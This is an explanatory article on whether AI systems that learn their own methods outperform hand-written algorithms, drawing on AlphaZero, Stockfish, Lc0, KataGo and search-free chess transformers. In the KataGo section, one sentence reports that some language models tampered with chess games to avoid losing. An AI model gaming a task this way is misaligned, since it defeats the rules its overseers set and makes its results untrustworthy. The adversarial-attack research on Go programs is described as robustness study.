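# Do AI systems that choose their own methods find better strategies than fixed algorithms?

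## What does it mean for an AI system to choose its own method?

Most software follows a procedure that a person wrote. A payroll program carries out the same steps every month, and when it pays someone the wrong amount, a programmer can look for the faulty line. With some artificial intelligence (AI) systems, people instead specify what counts as success, and the system develops its own method, usually through a long period of training. Researchers have compared the two kinds of system in board games, puzzles, drone races, planning problems and office work, and each kind has done better in some of the comparisons.

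A programmer can plan a delivery van's route through twenty addresses with a simple rule: the van always drives to the nearest address not yet visited, then returns to its depot when none remain. This rule is a fixed algorithm, a procedure whose steps people specified in advance. It is fast and predictable, but it sometimes leaves one address on the far side of town for the end of the day. Far better route solvers build a whole tour and then improve it piece by piece, but they are fixed algorithms too, because people wrote every step. Alternatively, a programmer can give a system the map, the addresses and a score to improve, such as total driving time, and let it practise on simulated days. The system may learn to clear a distant suburb before the afternoon traffic builds, even though no programmer told it to. The score is the system's objective, and the way it ends up choosing actions is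 its strategy.

In this comparison, autonomy means how much of the choice of method people leave to the system when they give it a goal. Researchers also use the word in other ways. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and they note that the field has no standard definition even of "agent". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly measures autonomy by how far designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement. By that measure, a driverless van following the nearest-address rule is highly autonomous, although it doesn't choose its method. A system that invents its own routes but waits for a dispatcher to approve each one has little autonomy by the same measure, although it does choose its method.

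Underspecification is a better name for freedom of method. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished". The paper lists it as one of four traits that make a system more agentic, along with directness of impact (the system affects the world without a human in between), goal-directedness and long-term planning. All four come in degrees. The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary, while a more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. The paper places "autonomy" closest to directness of impact, citing factory robots that run for long periods without an operator but do only what their makers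 specified. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, later adopted the same four traits.

### Which choices a system can take over

People can let an AI system choose some parts of its method and decide the rest themselves. The most important parts are how the system judges a situation, how it searches, and which steps it takes as it runs.

A system planning a route has to judge whether a half-finished tour is promising. It can do this with an evaluation function, a rule that estimates how good a position or state is. People can write one by hand. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with roughly 8,000 features, according to notes by the writer Michael Nielsen. Many of the features came from expert knowledge of chess, and some came from analysing games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost. One feature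 gave a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn. A system can also learn its evaluation function, as the later program AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

Search means trying out possible sequences of actions in a model of the problem before acting. Twenty addresses can be visited in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and a machine that checked 200 million a second, Deep Blue's peak rate for chess positions, would need nearly four centuries to check them all. A search therefore has to skip almost every sequence. Often a heuristic determines which ones to skip. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as the nearest-address rule, that guides a search or builds a decent solution quickly without any guarantee. Programmers can specify which sequences to explore and when to stop, or leave some of these decisions to training.

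A system can also choose what to do while it runs, such as when a road is closed or a customer is out. A policy is a mapping from what a system observes to what it does next. Developers who don't write the policy themselves usually obtain it through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. The van's system tries a next stop, finishes the simulated day, receives a higher reward for a shorter drive, and shifts its later choices towards those that came before high rewards. Systems built on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can have the same freedom when no developer has fixed the order of their steps in code. Anthropic, which makes such models, reserves the word "agents" for systems in which the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool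 usage", in the definition that Lassiter and Bent quote.

A system can have some of these freedoms without the others. For example, a chess program can combine a hand-written search with a learned evaluation function. Many of the systems with the best records are hybrids of some sort, so a claim that "the freer system won" means little unless we know which part of the method the system was free to choose.

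People usually still set the objective and the list of permitted actions. The delivery company decides that driving time is the score and that vans stay on public roads. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance scheme written at ExxonMobil, describes five levels of autonomy that an organisation might allow. At the fourth, an agent carries out long, open-ended work and nobody approves its individual actions, but people set the goals, success criteria and guardrails beforehand. Even at the fifth, people write the policies it operates under. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at the first three levels. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) revives a 1990 scheme in which systems develop their own objectives, but only at the highest level. Whether the objective people write down matches what they actually want is a separate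 problem.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for letting AI systems choose their own methods comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In an early short note, Sutton (2001) complained that AI had neglected what he saw as its essential objective, which was to make the system itself responsible for decisions and organisation. On this view, a program that worked well because its designers had been clever about one problem did not count for much, however useful it was. This was an opinion about the field's purpose, and eighteen years later he made a claim about which methods work.

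Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that "general methods that leverage computation" are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a system only by building in what people know about the problem, and this helps at first. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available. The built-in knowledge then stops helping and can even get in the way, because it complicates the system and makes the extra computation harder to use. Sutton singles out search and learning as the two techniques that can continue to make use of more computation.

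He gives four cases. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov while most computer-chess researchers were pursuing methods based on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned to value positions through self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical models that did much more computing beat entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers used to program edge detection and other features by hand, but have since replaced these with neural networks that learn their own features.

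The chess example does not quite support what people often take from Sutton's essay, because Deep Blue was itself a fixed algorithm. People wrote its search and much of its evaluation function, so the losing approach in 1997 was a different style of hand-written program. Sutton contrasts human knowledge with computation, which is close to, but not the same as, contrasting fixed methods with self-chosen ones. Nielsen goes further and calls Deep Blue a triumph of expert knowledge as well as of search. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. He also complains that Sutton's "ultimately" gives no date, so the claim can't help anyone decide what to build for the next five years.

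Within about a week of the essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a different objection in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI systems still rely on human knowledge. Networks that label images succeed partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Making a network learn this from scratch would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. When designers leave such knowledge out, a system can make mistakes that no person would. Brooks cites a network for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Fixing this with a larger training set only shifts the human work to collecting and labelling examples. Brooks concluded that we should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity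 and electricity.

Sutton does not seem to have answered Brooks by name, but he partly answered the objection in the interview *Richard Sutton*, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why a system should not start from human knowledge and then learn from experience. Sutton said that nothing in principle makes this a bad idea, but that in practice it has always turned out badly because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach and lose to whoever has the more scalable method. He presented the psychological part of this explanation as speculation. His answer explains why one should build in as little as possible, but it does not address Brooks's point that much of what people build in goes uncounted. Sutton has since softened his position, or at least stated it more mildly. In a lecture at MIT, he predicted that future textbooks will recommend building in "some good domain knowledge"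 and letting the system grow the rest, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

The record may not carry over to new problems. In the interview with Patel, Sutton himself called the lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy. Language calls for particular caution. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, points out that a game program can generate unlimited practice by playing, whereas people have to write good text before a language model can learn from it. A win in Go is therefore weak evidence about tasks without a simulator.

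### The containment argument

A different argument doesn't rely on history. Suppose the freer system could behave exactly as the fixed algorithm does. Then it can use every strategy open to the fixed algorithm, as well as others. Its best reachable score, meaning the score of the best strategy it could in principle use, is therefore at least as high as the fixed algorithm's.

Chan and colleagues outline this argument when explaining why companies will want more agentic systems. The space of possible solutions is larger, so it may include some that are more efficient than any a person would have found. Their evidence is a single move, the 37th in a game that the program AlphaGo won against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to onlookers. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* makes the converse point. When a programmer first divides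 a learning system's task into a hierarchy of subtasks, the hierarchy rules out some policies, possibly including the best one.

But a good strategy that the system never finds is worth nothing. The shortfall is the gap between the best reachable score and the score of the strategy the system actually finds:

score obtained = best reachable score − shortfall

In an invented example for the van, the nearest-address rule scores 80 out of 100. The rule is a single strategy, so 80 is also its best reachable score. The best strategy a learning system could find scores 95. If training stops 10 points short of that, the learning system scores 85 and beats the rule, but if it stops 20 points short, the system scores 75 and the company should have kept the rule. The break-even shortfall is 15 points, the difference between the two best reachable scores.

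Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from limited examples, splits the same gap more finely. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) sets out three errors in plain terms:

- Approximation error is the distance between the ideal answer and the closest thing to it that the system could represent at all.
- Estimation error arises because the system learns from a finite set of examples, and what fits those examples best is not quite what works best in general.
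- Optimization error arises when training does not reach even the best fit to the examples, for instance because it settles in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves.

Approximation error determines the best reachable score, and the other two errors make up the shortfall from it. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes how a larger set of networks, which gives the system more freedom, lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, which comes from limited data. For example, a flexible network that trains on one month of deliveries may learn that month's roadworks. More freedom may increase the shortfall, but it does not have to. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), which argues that textbooks need an update, describes larger sets as commonly associated with larger estimation error but does not call this a law.

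More data shrinks the estimation error, but *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) adds that it also tends to increase the computation needed to train to the same precision. Sutton's essay can be read as a bet that cheap computation will reduce the shortfall by allowing more practice and longer training. The learning system's score would rise from 75 towards 95, while the nearest-address rule would score 80 on any machine. Brooks's point also still holds, because the designers' knowledge is often what keeps the shortfall small enough to accept.

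The containment argument assumes that the learning system can carry out the fixed strategy, which may not be true. A neural network can compute only the functions that its size and layout allow, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) defines approximation error as the limitation imposed by that set of functions. A good route solver repeatedly swaps pairs of stops and keeps each improvement, for as many rounds as the tour needs. A simple network that maps addresses straight to a route uses the same number of layers for every problem, so for a tour of two thousand stops there may be no setting of its weights that reproduces the solver's answer. A sufficiently large network might manage it, but that is little help if nobody can afford to train one. The simple network's best possible score might then be 78, below the fixed rule's 80, however long it is trained. One way to make the fixed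 strategy available is to let the learning system call the solver as a tool, though the system can still lose by failing to call it when it should.

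## Did programs that taught themselves beat hand-built ones at board games?

Chess suits self-taught programs because the objective is clear, the rules determine exactly where each move leads, and a program can practise against itself for as long as the computing budget allows. But the fixed algorithms it has to beat are unusually good, because programmers have been improving them since the 1950s. In December 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced that its program AlphaZero, starting from only the rules of chess, had beaten one of the strongest hand-built programs in the world.

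### How a hand-built engine chooses a move

AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish, a free chess program (or engine) that volunteers maintain. Like Deep Blue, Stockfish looks ahead by search. It tries its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its answers to those replies, down to some depth. It scores the positions it reaches with its evaluation function, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. Each move's score is therefore the score of the position after the opponent's best reply. This procedure is called minimax.

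Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer as a full search with less work. Suppose Stockfish has examined its first move and found that it would be 0.3 pawns ahead even after the best reply. The first reply it examines to its second move leaves it a whole pawn behind. The opponent may have even stronger replies, but the second move is already worse than the first, so the program can skip the rest of that branch without any risk of missing a better move. It can skip more positions when it examines good moves early. With ideal ordering, a search that would otherwise visit a billion positions needs only tens of thousands.

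*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, describes how Stockfish 8 evaluated chess positions. It used a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure, king safety and having both bishops. People chose the features and set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Because the sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange of pieces, Stockfish first ran a smaller search to play out any captures and checks.

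Stockfish also skipped branches that alpha-beta search alone would have kept. One of these shortcuts assumes that passing would be worse than making a move. If a position still looks excellent after a pass, the program doesn't study it further. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every available move does harm, so the programmers added a rule to spot positions where this is likely. Stockfish could also use a book of prepared openings and tables giving the perfect move in any position with six pieces or fewer. These parts drew on decades of chess knowledge, little of which would help anyone write a program for another game.

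### How AlphaZero learns to choose a move

AlphaZero uses none of these techniques. It has a single neural network that takes the position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value that estimates the result of the game. The probabilities are a first guess at which moves to examine. The value ranges from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with 0 for a draw. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

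The network guides a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero builds up a tree of positions through a series of simulations. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates this new position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move along the path, with the sign reversed for the other player's moves. At each step on the way down, the search follows the move with the highest selection score:

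selection score = Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, and n is the number of those simulations. P is the probability that the network gave the move, and N is the number of simulations that have continued from the position through any of its moves. The second term, weighted by the constant c, is a bonus for moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

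In an invented position with three legal moves, let c be 1.25 and let the search have run 100 simulations, so that √N is 10:

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retake a pawn | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Develop a knight | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Sacrifice a bishop | 0.10 | 2 | −0.15 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The next simulation tries the sacrifice, even though it has the lowest average and the network gave it the lowest probability. If the new position is worth 0.60, the sacrifice's average rises to 0.10 and its selection score to about 0.41, so the search tries the sacrifice again. If the new position is worth −0.60, the score falls to about 0.01 and the search tries the knight move instead. ChessBase, a chess news site, noted that in the final version of AlphaZero the formula also widened the search as the number of simulations grew.

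When the simulations end, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. During training, it instead picks a move at random, favoring moves in proportion to how often it tried them, so that its practice games vary.

The search also provides the material for retraining. Suppose 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used for each training move, end with 480 for the pawn, 80 for the knight and 240 for the sacrifice. The shares are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, whereas the network's first guess was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Silver and colleagues adjust the network to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

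loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c′‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. If the network predicted 0.1 and the player won, the term is 0.81. The second term compares the search's shares π with the network's probabilities p, summed over the moves. In the example it is about 1.12, and it would fall to about 0.90 if the network matched the shares exactly. The third term discourages large parameters θ, and c′ sets how strongly.

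This makes the network imitate its own search. The search normally chooses a better move than the network's first guess because it looks ahead, so imitating it improves the network. The next search then starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats. The final results of the games keep the training directed at winning, since the network could otherwise learn to imitate a mistaken search.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training and finished training after nine. The short time is a little misleading because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, to generate 44 million practice games. A single chip would have needed more than five years.

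AlphaZero was also a hybrid of hand-built and learned parts. DeepMind's researchers wrote the search procedure, gave the program the rules and matched the network's inputs to the grid of the board. Training determined how the program judged positions and which moves it examined first. Other networks have since played strong chess without search, but AlphaZero's match results came from its network and search together.

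Programmers had tried learned evaluation functions in chess long before AlphaZero. NeuroChess, from 1995, won 13% of its games against the hand-built program GnuChess, and Giraffe, twenty years later, reached roughly the level of an international master. Both used alpha-beta search, a form of minimax. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search may suit a network better because it averages evaluations over many positions, which tends to cancel out the network's occasional large errors. Minimax passes the largest of these errors up to the final decision, because it selects the positions with the best evaluations, including overestimates. They did not test this explanation separately.

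### The matches against Stockfish

In the 2017 match, each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. DeepMind also ran twelve matches that started from openings popular with human players. AlphaZero won 290 of those 1,200 games and lost 24.

Many people in computer chess thought AlphaZero's match against Stockfish was unfair. Each move had a fixed time of one minute, so Stockfish couldn't use its ability to save time for difficult positions. Stockfish also had little memory for storing positions it had already searched. ChessBase reported 32 megabytes, a figure that caused much of the outrage, although the preprint gives one gigabyte. Critics also complained that AlphaZero had run on a "supercomputer", since few of them could tell how powerful its four TPUs were.

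DeepMind then ran a longer match under conditions much closer to those of a computer chess tournament. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and that Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory and a set of endgame tables. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest.

With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and about 57% in the second. The critics were wrong about the winner but seem to have had a point about the margin. However, longer games also tend to produce more draws, and DeepMind had updated AlphaZero between the matches. According to the Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish by almost the same margin. When DeepMind gave Stockfish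 a strong opening book, Stockfish won a substantial number of games in which AlphaZero played black, but it still lost the match.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. When DeepMind gave AlphaZero less time than Stockfish, AlphaZero stayed ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's time, examining roughly one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's, and fell behind only with a thirtieth. Its network was far slower than a hand-written evaluation function, but it directed the search so well that the lost speed mattered little.

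The same method worked in other games. In the 2018 tests, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion program for shogi (Japanese chess). In Go it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero had also learned by playing itself, so the Go result doesn't compare a self-taught program with a hand-built one.

AlphaZero also found ways of playing that its opponents' programmers had not built in. It rediscovered the most popular human openings during training, but in matches it gave up pieces early for advantages that appeared only much later. Conventional engines tended to avoid this because their evaluation functions put so much weight on material. Garry Kasparov wrote, in an editorial that ChessBase quotes, that programs usually reflect the "priorities and prejudices of programmers", whereas AlphaZero's style "reflects the truth" because it programs itself. He seems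 right about other programs, but he is too generous to AlphaZero, since a program that learns from its own games can pick up prejudices from them.

### How Stockfish took the title back

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody outside the company could enter it in a tournament. Volunteers rebuilt the method as Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, which learned from games that supporters generated on their own computers. Lc0 has mainly competed against Stockfish in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where the organisers provide the hardware and choose the openings. Each season ends with a final, now 100 games long, between the two best engines.

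Stockfish's programmers had meanwhile kept improving their fixed algorithm. They estimated that Stockfish 11, released in January 2020 with its evaluation still hand-written, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. A 100-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 64%. AlphaZero's score in the 1,000-game match corresponds to a lead of only about 50 points. Stockfish 11 may therefore have been stronger than the published AlphaZero without using a neural network, but the two never played each other, and an engine's gains against its own earlier versions often shrink against other opponents.

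Lc0 kept improving too, so its finals against Stockfish are a better test. The two met in four finals while Stockfish still had a hand-written evaluation function:

| Season | Ended | Stockfish | Lc0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 15 | May 2019 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| 17 | April 2020 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 18 | July 2020 | 53.5 | 46.5 |

They won two finals each, and Lc0 led by 202 points to 198 over the 400 games. The self-taught program and the hand-built one were about equally strong, each on the type of hardware that suited it.

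Then Stockfish's programmers replaced the part of their program that AlphaZero had shown to be weak. On 6 August 2020 they added a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which programmers of shogi engines had invented. AlphaZero's network recalculates everything for each position, but NNUE can keep most of the calculations in its first and largest layer because a move usually changes only one or two pieces. The program subtracts the contribution of a piece on its old square, adds its contribution on the new one, and reruns only the small layers that follow. An ordinary processor can do this fast enough to search many millions of positions a second.

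Stockfish's developers trained the network on millions of positions that an engine had already scored by searching to a moderate depth, so it learned to estimate immediately what the engine would have found by looking several moves ahead. They then added the new evaluation to the existing alpha-beta search. In 60,000 fast test games against the hand-written evaluation, the learned one won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points. In a second test, with longer games and eight processor threads, the gain was 89 points.

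The NNUE tests are more informative about learned evaluation than the AlphaZero matches. AlphaZero and Stockfish differed in evaluation, search and hardware, so nobody could tell how much each contributed. In the NNUE tests, only the evaluation changed, and the learned one was clearly better. The result also weakens the suggestion that a network needs a search that averages out its errors, because alpha-beta search worked very well with a network once the network was fast enough.

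The next release, Stockfish 12, won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11 (a pair is two games from the same opening, with the colours swapped). The program kept some of its old evaluation function alongside the network until Stockfish 16.1, which instead used a second, smaller network for positions where one side was far ahead.

They kept the hand-written search, and people still devise its rules for skipping moves. When a volunteer proposes a change, other volunteers' computers play tens of thousands of games between the old and new versions, and the change goes in only if the results support it. The search therefore depends on both human knowledge and an enormous amount of computation, the two things Sutton contrasts.

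Stockfish has won all nine TCEC finals it has played against Lc0 since adopting NNUE, the closest by 52 to 48. Chessdom, which organises the championship, lists season 29, which ended in April 2026, as Stockfish's twelfth title in a row. The run began in July 2020, just before Stockfish adopted NNUE, so the learned evaluation did not start it but probably explains why it has lasted. No later season had finished by early October 2026. The developers have since released Stockfish 19, which gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 in their tests.

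Lc0 did not reach the season 29 final. It finished third in the qualifying division with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and a newcomer called Reckless with 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Reckless has the same basic design as Stockfish, an alpha-beta search with a small learned evaluation function. Stockfish beat Reckless 59 to 41 in the final.

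One season is weak evidence that Lc0 has fallen behind Reckless. In the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Blass (2026) pointed out that Lc0 had scored more than 41 points in each of its recent lost finals, with totals between 41.5 and 48. Another poster noted that Lc0 had scored 50% against Stockfish in the qualifying division, but Blass discounted this because the two had played so few games there. There is much better evidence that Stockfish is stronger than Lc0 in long matches, from 900 games over five years.

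### Hardware and shared data

The two designs are hard to compare fairly because they suit different hardware. A large network such as Lc0's runs best on graphics processors, which perform many simple calculations at once, while alpha-beta search runs best on ordinary processor cores. There is no obvious way to decide how many cores are equivalent to one graphics processor.

DeepMind's researchers compared one of AlphaZero's TPUs with the Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy. ChessBase added that a card costing $1,200 performed almost as well, so AlphaZero's match machine was expensive but not a supercomputer. Training AlphaZero had taken much more computing power. Stockfish's programmers had also used a great deal of computing over the years to test their changes. The match conditions did not account for the computing used to develop either program.

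TCEC gives both conventional and neural-network engines powerful hardware. In season 17, which Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) won, the conventional engines had 88 processor cores and the neural-network engines had four high-end graphics cards. In season 26, Lc0 ran on two A100 data-centre graphics processors and 52 processor cores, and lost the final 57 to 43. One forum poster compared Lc0's graphics power to "tying a rocket to a horse" and thought the engine was getting too much help.

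A different measure could produce a different winner. The matches with unequal time suggest that AlphaZero's design would win easily if both programs examined the same number of positions. On a phone or an ordinary laptop, Stockfish has a large advantage because its network was designed for such processors. TCEC's results apply to long games on expensive machines, where the ranking has already changed once.

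Stockfish's documentation also credits Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) with providing the data that Stockfish's developers use to train their networks. This data comes from games that Lc0 played against itself, so Stockfish, which keeps beating Lc0, has learned to judge positions from Lc0's games. It combines this with a search that people designed and a network small enough to keep that search fast. Lc0's developers have also moved towards training on stored games. By late 2024, they trained most of their networks on data from earlier rounds of self-play instead of starting each one from random moves.

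Stockfish's titles are hard to call a victory for fixed algorithms, because people no longer write the evaluation function, where learning won decisively. They still write the search, and the engines with hand-written alpha-beta search have the best record. AlphaZero's search was also hand-written, so none of these matches tested a search procedure that a program had learned.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

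Tournament results measure how a program does against opponents that are trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested a program against an opponent that looks only for mistakes. The program was KataGo, which learned Go by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. The researchers kept KataGo's network fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy against it, meaning a policy that learns to beat one particular opponent.

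A program trained to exploit its opponent's weaknesses won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo was superhuman. The program was still weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It followed the rules, unlike some language models, which have tampered with chess games to avoid losing.

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a connected group of stones is removed from the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. The adversary's main method is to let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's own stones, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo keeps evaluating the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late to save it, and the capture usually decides the game.

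Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the attack and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer during play. The attack also worked to some extent against other Go programs that had learned by self-play. Giving KataGo more time to search reduced its losses but did not eliminate them.

KataGo probably has this weakness because it learned by playing itself, and large rings under attack are rare in such games. Its network seems to have learned a way of judging groups that works for nearly all shapes but fails for this one. A programmer's rule would also have had gaps, but someone could have looked for them by reading the rule. Nobody could find this gap by reading KataGo's network, and millions of practice games had not exposed it. KataGo's shortfall, tiny against the opponents it trained on, was enormous against one it had never met.

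Hand-built Go programs were much weaker than KataGo against ordinary opponents, and Wang and colleagues did not compare the two kinds, so their results don't show that hand-built programs were better. Hybrid chess programs also have blind spots. In one game Lc0 built a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent cannot break, but Stockfish kept scoring itself more than five pawns ahead for over a hundred moves before the game ended in a draw.

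KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions with rings to its training, and this helped against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was this training on positions that people had constructed. The second was to repeatedly train a new attacker and then train KataGo to resist it. The third was to replace the usual kind of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original design caused the weakness.

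Some of the defences stopped the known attacks. But when Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the defended programs, the adversaries won more than three-quarters of their games against each defence. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring.

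## Can a network plan without being given a search algorithm?

AlphaZero, Lc0 and Stockfish all rely on a search algorithm that people wrote. A network with more freedom would have to play well without search or develop its own. To test whether networks can do either, researchers have switched off the search in trained programs and measured how well the networks play alone. They have also trained networks that never had a search algorithm and looked inside them for signs of planning.

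### Playing without search

AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that came just before AlphaZero, also combined a single network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the network alone by always playing the move it rated most probable. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the full program, with five seconds of search per move, reached 5,185. Taken literally, that gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though Elo ratings are unreliable over such large gaps. The network was still a strong player, rated close to the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which used search and had a rating of 3,144.

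However, the network had learned by imitating its own search, as AlphaZero's did, so it kept some of the benefit of searching after the researchers switched the search off.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to store as much of a search as they could in a network. They collected positions from 10 million human games on the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each estimate. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the transformer scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

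Ruoss and colleagues compared their largest transformer with other programs, with and without search. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs, so they aren't comparable with human ratings:

| Player | Search | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
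| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Lc0, move probabilities only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Lc0, values only | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Lc0 | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search added 478 points to the better of AlphaZero's two search-free versions and 440 to the better of Lc0's. The transformer nearly matched AlphaZero with search on puzzles, but it was 171 points weaker in games and 412 points weaker than the Stockfish version used to train it. A puzzle lasts only a few moves, whereas a single tactical mistake can lose a long game.

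The transformer's better-known rating is a grandmaster-level 2895, from fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs on the same site, it was rated 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The transformer also had some help from search in winning positions, where it often gave several moves nearly the same score and switched between plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish also scored them all above 99%, played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

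Stockfish had also supplied every training label, so although the transformer learned its own way of computing the estimates, it was estimating what Stockfish's search would find. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than Stockfish. Their experiment shows that a network can do much of a search's work after training on billions of the search's results, which is far less than discovering how to plan.

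The training method also made a difference. The transformer sorts the chance of winning into narrow bins, and *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that it learned better when each label was spread over neighbouring bins. With this change, a transformer of the same size caught up on puzzles with AlphaZero running 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues adopted the change. They also varied the number of layers in a smaller transformer without changing its number of parameters. It solved 54.7% of the puzzles with two layers and 81.3% with sixteen, and further layers didn't help. A deeper network can carry out more steps of computation in sequence, so it may be doing some kind of step-by-step calculation, but the scores don't show what kind.

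Lc0's networks learned from self-play and were stronger without search than the transformer. In a few positions, a network can outperform search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Lc0 project, shows a position in which a network finds the only move that builds a fortress and correctly evaluates the result as a draw. Searching deeper helps little against a fortress because the side with more pieces still seems to be winning at every depth the search can reach. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later Lc0 network as grandmaster strength from its move probabilities alone. The paper's own match is weak evidence for this because the opponent, who lost all five games, was rated above 2100, far below grandmaster level.

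### Trading search for training

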